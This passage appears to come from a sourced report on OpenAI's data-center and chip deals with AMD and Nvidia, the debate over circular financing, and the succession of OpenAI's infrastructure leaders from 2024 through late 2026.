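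Timing may be the hardest part. OpenAI commits to sites years before they open, so investors have to cover the costs in the meantime, and they will do so only while they believe the revenue will come. In October 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target for annualized revenue. In *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, Rao (2026) presents this as an effort to calm them.

### Brockman's return and the Scaling group

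Brockman's importance to OpenAI's compute scaling was not obvious in 2024. That August he began a sabbatical of several months. News outlets reported that he and Altman had agreed on it because Brockman's demanding style was causing tension within teams, but an OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the break was Brockman's own decision.

Brockman came back in November 2024 and told staff in a memo that he was working with Altman on a new role focused on "significant technical challenges". Within weeks he had a new group called Scaling, which combined the deep-learning engineers from OpenAI's research and product sides. Its job was to make sure OpenAI had enough compute to train and run its models, and to use it as efficiently as possible. The group therefore worked on both training new models and serving ChatGPT to millions of people, which compete for the same machines.

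Brockman also recruited for the work, and by July 2025 he had hired Uday Ruddarraju and Mike Dalton from xAI, David Lau from Tesla, Spas Lazarov from data-center engineering at Apple, and Angela Fan, an AI researcher, from Meta. Most of them knew how to build or run large computing systems, work that OpenAI had previously left largely to Microsoft.

Brockman's influence on the targets is harder to establish. Hoeschele recalled asking, around 2022, how much compute OpenAI would need, and said Brockman had "always been the voice" on the scale required. That fits Brockman's hardware projections from 2017. But a Washington technology consultant with friends at OpenAI told Goldman that Brockman "does not go sideways with Sam on company strategy", especially on partnerships. Brockman may well have been the first to argue for the big totals that Altman has announced.

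### The AMD deal

Brockman's role is clearest in OpenAI's agreement with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. The companies announced it on October 6, 2025. OpenAI would deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026, and could acquire up to about 10 percent of AMD.

AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million new shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price passes set levels, the last of which is $600. At that price the full holding would be worth $96 billion. The new shares dilute the stakes of AMD's existing shareholders, but those shareholders also gain if the order makes AMD a serious competitor to Nvidia. They seemed happy with the trade, as AMD's stock rose 24 percent on the day the deal was announced.

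Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told Goldman that the talks were unlike any she had held with other potential partners. Such partnerships normally start with a small order, followed by a bigger one if it goes well, but Brockman wanted the whole deal at once. "I think Greg was like, 'Failure is not an option,'" Su said, and she considered his insistence on thinking big essential to the deal.

Su was promoting the agreement on television with Brockman at the time, so she had good reason to be generous. Still, she is a first-hand witness from the other company, and the evidence for who negotiated OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft is weaker. Her account does not establish whose idea the stock was.

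The chips are arriving more gradually than Brockman's approach to the talks might suggest. By November 2026, AMD's first Helios systems, racks that combine many of its GPUs, were running work for OpenAI and four other customers, according to Duprey. On November 16, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips for six years. That capacity should come online in stages, starting in the first half of 2027 and finishing by early 2028 (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). TensorWave is the first specialist AI cloud company that OpenAI and AMD have named as a provider under their six-gigawatt deal, and its contract covers less than 8 percent of the total.

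### How Nvidia's $100 billion became $30 billion

On September 22, 2025, two weeks before the AMD announcement, OpenAI and Nvidia announced an even larger arrangement. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. This was a letter of intent, as Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) explains, although many reports treated it as a finished deal. Nvidia would have paid in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. That works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, about a fifth of the full cost of building one.

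Nvidia soon warned its investors that the companies might never reach a final agreement. In December its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed that they had not signed one and that Nvidia had left the plan out of its sales forecast. By late January 2026 the talks were "on ice", and some people at Nvidia had doubts about OpenAI's business model. Altman called reports of a rift "insanity".

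On February 27 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and Nvidia. Nvidia bought shares, and its investment did not depend on how quickly OpenAI built data centers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that the original $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public. He expected the $30 billion to be Nvidia's last investment before then.

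OpenAI lost up to $70 billion of possible funding, but the money it received came with fewer conditions. Nvidia kept OpenAI as a customer, and in August 2026 Huang said OpenAI had committed to substantial purchases through 2030. Duprey puts these at about 12 gigawatts, more than was planned in the original letter. Nvidia also supported OpenAI that month by guaranteeing part of the value of the Ohio campus.

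### The charge of circularity

Critics complained of circular financing well before Nvidia's Ohio guarantee. Under the September 2025 plan, Nvidia would have given OpenAI cash, OpenAI would have spent much of it on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would have reported the purchases as sales. Higher sales tend to raise Nvidia's share price, which makes it easier for Nvidia to fund more customers, and no step in this loop requires demand from anyone outside the two companies.

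Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told NBC in October 2025 that the AI business had "a healthy part and an unhealthy part". He described the unhealthy part as deals between related companies, which he thought could artificially prop up their valuations. He warned that if investors decided the ties were too close, there would be "some deflating activity". That would hurt companies such as Nvidia, Oracle and the cloud provider CoreWeave, whose fortunes depend on OpenAI's.

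Goldman considers the AMD deal "symbiotic" and not circular in the same way, because AMD does not give OpenAI cash. The difference is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI could sell its AMD shares to pay for AMD's chips. It earns those shares partly through rises in AMD's share price, which its own order helped to bring about. A high valuation would then fund some of the hardware, which is close to what worried Luria.

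Brockman accepted part of the criticism. "There's a lot of froth that I see, but with serious fundamentals underneath", he told Heath (2025), in *Q&A*, hours after television interviews about the AMD deal. He expected to do more "creative" deals with other suppliers, and he has said that the "avalanche of demand" for AI makes unusual financing necessary. His point is that a supplier's help with financing does no harm if the final customers are real. That's true, and manufacturers have long lent money to their buyers. But the argument still depends on whether OpenAI's revenue will grow fast enough, and Brockman had a forecast of that growth rather than the evidence Luria wanted.

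The exposure has grown since then. Nvidia expects AI labs that it supports with its own balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business next year, according to Duprey. Nvidia earned $96 billion in its second quarter, so that share would be worth about $96 billion a year even without further growth. OpenAI's other partners are financially stretched too. SoftBank has raised a $60 billion bond, partly to keep funding its investment in OpenAI, and Oracle has said a single data center could expose it to a $7 billion power guarantee (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*).

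Nvidia's shares fell almost 29 percent in the month before November 17, 2026, and CoreWeave reported a quarterly loss of $709 million. This looks like the deflation Luria predicted, but Huang had also left Nvidia by then and AI stocks were falling generally, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from worries about circular deals. When an interviewer asked Altman whether Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio was still as credible without Huang, he said, "I think people still trust their guarantees very much." His remark about chip makers all counting on the same few buyers was closer to Luria's view.

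### Does infrastructure still report to Brockman?

In late 2025 Brockman was in charge of infrastructure. Hoeschele reported to him, and Heath described him as overseeing Stargate. His role became less clear in August 2026, when Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, left the company. WorldPing's *OpenAI loses a top data center exec*, summarizing TechCrunch's coverage, mentions a reorganization "shifting his reporting line away from President Greg Brockman" and putting Sachin Katti in charge of the group. On a quick reading, this could suggest that Brockman had lost control of infrastructure.

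According to TechRadar, which cited The Wall Street Journal, Malone stopped reporting to Brockman and began reporting to Katti. Katti had reported to Brockman since joining OpenAI in late 2025, and there is no good evidence that this changed while he held the job. The reorganization most likely added a manager between Brockman and the data-center staff but left Brockman with overall responsibility. OpenAI confirmed that it had reorganized infrastructure, but its statement did not address Brockman's role.

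It is less certain who has overseen the work since Ruddarraju replaced Katti in October 2026. Brockman recruited Ruddarraju, but it is not publicly clear whether Ruddarraju reports to him.

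## Who has run the infrastructure teams inside OpenAI

The jobs below Brockman have changed hands much more often than his own. In 2025 Peter Hoeschele, Chris Malone and Keith Heyde ran most of OpenAI's data-center work, and by the end of August 2026 all three had left. Sachin Katti, who took charge of their teams in March 2026, announced in October that he was leaving too.

The table lists the main jobs. Journalists got many of the reporting lines from unnamed sources, and some are still unclear.

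| Person | Period | Title or role | Duties | Reported to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keith Heyde | Late 2024 to early 2026 | Director of physical infrastructure | Finding sites and getting data centers built | Unclear |
| Chris Malone | March 2025 to March 2026 | Head of data centers | Data-center engineering | Brockman |
| Peter Hoeschele | By May 2025 to March 2026 | Vice president, head of the Stargate team | Strategy and operations | Brockman |
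| Richard Ho | By November 2025 to the present | Vice president of hardware | Custom chips | Brockman |
| Sachin Katti | November 2025 to November 2026 | Head of compute infrastructure | All the Stargate teams, from March 2026 | Brockman |
| Peter Hoeschele | March to April 2026 | Head of partnerships | Agreements with cloud and chip companies | Katti |
| Chris Malone and Adrian Caulfield | From March 2026 (Malone until August) | Co-heads of engineering and design | Design of AI clusters and choice of locations | Katti |
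| Nick Saddock | From March 2026 | Head of site management | Progress and operation of data centers | Katti |
| Uday Ruddarraju | July to October 2026 | Chief technology officer for compute | Computing systems and, by August, the data-center team | Unclear |
| Uday Ruddarraju | Since October 14, 2026 | Head of compute and infrastructure | The whole compute organization | Unclear |

### Three heads in 2025

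Hoeschele was a long-time OpenAI employee and a former manager at the consulting firm Deloitte. *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang, 2025) gave his title in May 2025 as vice president of infrastructure strategy and operations. By December, Data Centre Magazine (2025) listed him as vice president of industrial compute, OpenAI's name for the organization that covers data centers and supply partnerships. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) used a version of the older title when it advertised a panel with him in March 2026. The titles probably describe much the same job.

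His work was mostly planning and business. The panel covered how OpenAI decides where to build and what happens when energy, land and supply chains limit its growth. Goldman described him as head of the Stargate team, which is more accurate than some reports' claim that he led the Stargate joint venture. Son chaired that company, which still had no board or chief executive in May 2025.

Hoeschele told Ghaffary and colleagues that Stargate's real origin was a paper on scaling laws that OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, published at the beginning of the decade. Amodei later co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Hoeschele told Goldman that "very few people in the world" had ever thought about what a gigawatt-scale data center requires. He gave Brockman much of the credit for bringing partners to the point of announcing deals.

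Malone, an engineer, had spent almost 12 years at Google working on data centers and computer hardware, then nearly five at Meta, according to *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026). He joined OpenAI in March 2025. "We're short on capacity constantly," he said in *Building OpenAI’s Stargate* (2025), a feature from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

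One problem he described there was that training can strain the local grid. Thousands of chips start and pause together, so a site's power demand can jump and drop suddenly. Engineers can smooth out these swings by managing the chips' power use or by installing batteries and capacitors. Malone preferred to store energy as close to the chips as possible because he wanted to get the most performance from them.

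Heyde's job was to find land and get data centers built on it. He told CNBC, in an interview that AllMind reposted, that he came from Meta in late 2024 and spent the days between Christmas and New Year looking at sites. OpenAI then reviewed proposals from around 800 applicants to host a Stargate data center, and about 20 sites reached an advanced stage.

He told DCD that his work started with land and power, then moved to the building shell, then the computers. Another team handled finance. "I try to assume that the money flywheel will provide what I need," he said. He thought the best size for a training site was between one and two gigawatts, because the network cables between the most distant machines become too long on anything larger. He said "the core art" of the job was knowing which data centers OpenAI should develop alone and which it should share with partners.

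Hoeschele led Stargate, Malone was head of data centers, and CNBC called Heyde head of infrastructure. It is hard to tell from these titles who was responsible for what, apparently because OpenAI had organized its teams by project. Deep News' *OpenAI Appoints New Infrastructure Head Following Strategic Shift in Stargate Initiative*, a translated repost of reporting by The Information, says that Hoeschele and Malone ran separate data-center teams and each reported to Brockman, but not whom Heyde reported to.

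Joel Morris, the head of compute planning, worked outside the Stargate team. He estimated how much computing power OpenAI's products would need, on which chips and in which regions, and the Stargate team used those estimates to plan its sites.

### Katti comes from Intel

Intel announced on November 10, 2025 that Katti, its chief technology and AI officer, was leaving for OpenAI. He had held that post for seven months, according to Tom's Hardware. He had been at Intel for four years and had also led its work on networking and edge computing, which places computers close to their users (CRN's *Intel AI Leader Sachin Katti Decamps To OpenAI*).

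Before Intel, Katti was mainly an academic. He earned a doctorate from MIT in 2009, worked at Stanford and co-founded two companies. Kumu Networks sells radios that can send and receive at the same time, based on research from his lab, and Uhana used AI to monitor and tune mobile networks. He likes to say that he had no real job before Intel, according to Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026). He knew a lot about chips and networks but, unlike Malone, had not made his career in data centers.

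Brockman announced that Katti would work "on designing and building our compute infrastructure", as Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025) reported. Katti wrote that the infrastructure was for artificial general intelligence. Wheeler (2026) gave his title as head of compute infrastructure in a list of executive appointments.

Accounts differ on when Katti took control. Deep News reports that he was appointed head of infrastructure in late November 2025, while Data Center Dynamics reports that he took over Stargate in March 2026. Both can be right if he had the title for a few months before all the teams moved under him. As late as March 11, Bloomberg wrote that carrying out Altman's plans fell to him "in part".

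### The reorganization of March 2026

In mid-March The Information, citing two people familiar with the changes, reported that OpenAI had divided its computing work among three groups under Katti. One would design data centers, another would handle commercial partnerships, and a third would manage the sites.

Malone and Adrian Caulfield, a former engineering head at Microsoft, led the design group together. They had to rework the clusters of AI servers to suit OpenAI's models, including each cluster's size and location. Hoeschele led the partnerships group, called Ecosystems and Partnerships for Industrial Compute, or Epic. He became responsible for OpenAI's cloud contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, and its agreements with chip companies AMD and Cerebras.

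Nick Saddock, a former data-center director at Google's parent company, Alphabet, led site management. He worked with construction firms and network teams to get servers running as soon as possible in buildings that other companies were putting up for OpenAI. According to Deep News, Heyde had recently left and Saddock filled the gap.

The new structure suits a company that rents most of its capacity. Such a company still has to negotiate with suppliers, tell them what it needs and check that they deliver, and each of the new groups did one of those jobs. Under the old structure, a whole team had worked on data centers that OpenAI would build for itself.

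Katti's statement at the time covered growing demand for AI and the partners his team had brought together, but not the structure. The details of who led what therefore come mostly from unnamed sources, though OpenAI later partly supported them by referring to a leadership change in industrial compute.

Richard Ho's chip team stayed outside Katti's organization. Ho had led work on Google's own AI chips, and at OpenAI he was developing custom chips with the semiconductor company Broadcom, which has agreed to deploy 10 gigawatts of them by 2029. His team's work overlapped with that of Malone and Caulfield's group, which studied how different chips change what a data center needs. But Ho and Katti both reported to Brockman, and no one below Brockman had authority over both teams.

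Ho's team has since produced Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom AI chip. In September 2026 Ho, by then vice president of hardware, discussed the chip with Lorica and explained why controlling more of the hardware could make inference cheaper and faster (*Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, 2026).

### Who left, and what they said about it

The Information reported on April 9, 2026 that three senior people who had helped launch Stargate were leaving. Hoeschele had already left, after perhaps a month in charge of partnerships. Two others had told colleagues they would leave too: Shamez Hemani, who worked on compute strategy and new business deals, and Anuj Saharan, also a senior member of the compute organization.

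Early reports said all three were joining the same startup, according to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Reshapes Compute Team as Three Executives Exit and Stargate UK Pauses*. A day after The Information's story, Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026) reported that they were going to Meta. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but its report was more specific, and in October Constantin treated Hoeschele's move to Meta as settled. Constantin also cites Data Center Dynamics as naming Heyde and Hemani among the departures, but Heyde left earlier and is not one of the three in Bloomberg's report.

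OpenAI acknowledged the three departures without explaining them. Before Hoeschele left, OpenAI had set aside a plan to build data centers that he had helped start, and he had gone from reporting to the company's president to reporting to a newcomer. The timing fits, but there is no good evidence that either change was his reason for leaving.

Malone also left, in August. Hess (2026) wrote on August 26, in *Data center leader leaves OpenAI, latest in wave of high-level departures*, that Malone had left the previous week. OpenAI confirmed his departure on August 24.

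Some reports say Malone had been head of data centers for 18 months, and others say five. The longer figure is rounded up from the roughly 17 months he spent at OpenAI after joining in March 2025. The shorter one is too low, because DCD quoted him as head of data centers in November 2025, nine months before he left. It is probably measured from March 2026, when he became co-head of the design group. He probably began reporting to Katti then too, although some of the August coverage made that change sound more recent.

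By the time he left, other people were doing most of his work. Ruddarraju led the data-center team and Brent Mayo ran construction and delivery. Both had come from xAI. Spas Lazarov, who had come from Apple, led data-center engineering. Ruddarraju was also the unnamed chief technology officer for computing capacity whom TechRadar lists separately. He had announced that new title on LinkedIn a month earlier.

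Neither Malone nor OpenAI gave a reason for his exit. The company told TechCrunch only that it had "recently reorganized" its infrastructure group to support the scale and pace of the work. The Next Web speculated that people tend to leave such intense jobs once they have earned their shares. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence of why Malone left. OpenAI had lost more than a dozen senior people that year, and Brockman told The Wall Street Journal that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise".

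### Ruddarraju takes over

Ruddarraju studied computer science in Hyderabad, India, and at the University of Minnesota. He worked at eBay from 2013 to 2018 and then at Robinhood, a stock-trading company, according to Outlook Business' *Who Is Uday Ruddaraju?*. At xAI he headed infrastructure engineering and reported to Musk. He helped build the Colossus supercomputer and worked on the training of Grok 3, which used 100,000 GPUs. When he left for OpenAI in July 2025, he thanked Musk and called reporting to him the best part of the job.

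A year later, Ruddarraju became chief technology officer for compute. He announced the appointment in a post, and *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI* (Kulkarni, 2026) covered it on July 19. He wrote that his team had been bringing new capacity online and doing the systems work needed to train models such as GPT-5.6. He wanted to build "the world's largest compute footprint", and his job went beyond running the machines, since he included manufacturing and data-center construction in the work ahead.

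On October 14, 2026, Katti wrote on LinkedIn that he had "decided to move on to build something new". His last day would be November 15, and he would stay on as an adviser. An OpenAI spokesperson said Ruddarraju would replace him and lead the overall compute organization (Kumar, 2026, *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI “to build something new”*). Katti expressed "total confidence" in Ruddarraju. He is the only departing infrastructure head whose own explanation is public, but he did not say what he would build.

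Ruddarraju was already leading the data-center team by August, so his main new responsibility in October was the commercial work. He told Bloomberg that Katti had "done an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships" and that he would now have to spend more time on them. Constantin reported that the business leaders under Katti kept their jobs, so Ruddarraju did not have to start with a new team.

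GPT-Infra, which Katti had also run since July, moved to Ho, separately from the rest of Katti's work. It uses OpenAI's models for tasks such as designing chips, which Ho's team also does. Katti said GPT-Infra had become a real business with customers within three months.

Katti also wrote that OpenAI had secured "double-digit gigawatts" of new capacity during his year there. This is believable because the Ohio and Georgia projects alone total 11.2 gigawatts. But OpenAI does not expect either site to start operating before 2028, so Katti leaves most of the construction to his successor. Ruddarraju still appeared to be in charge in early December 2026.
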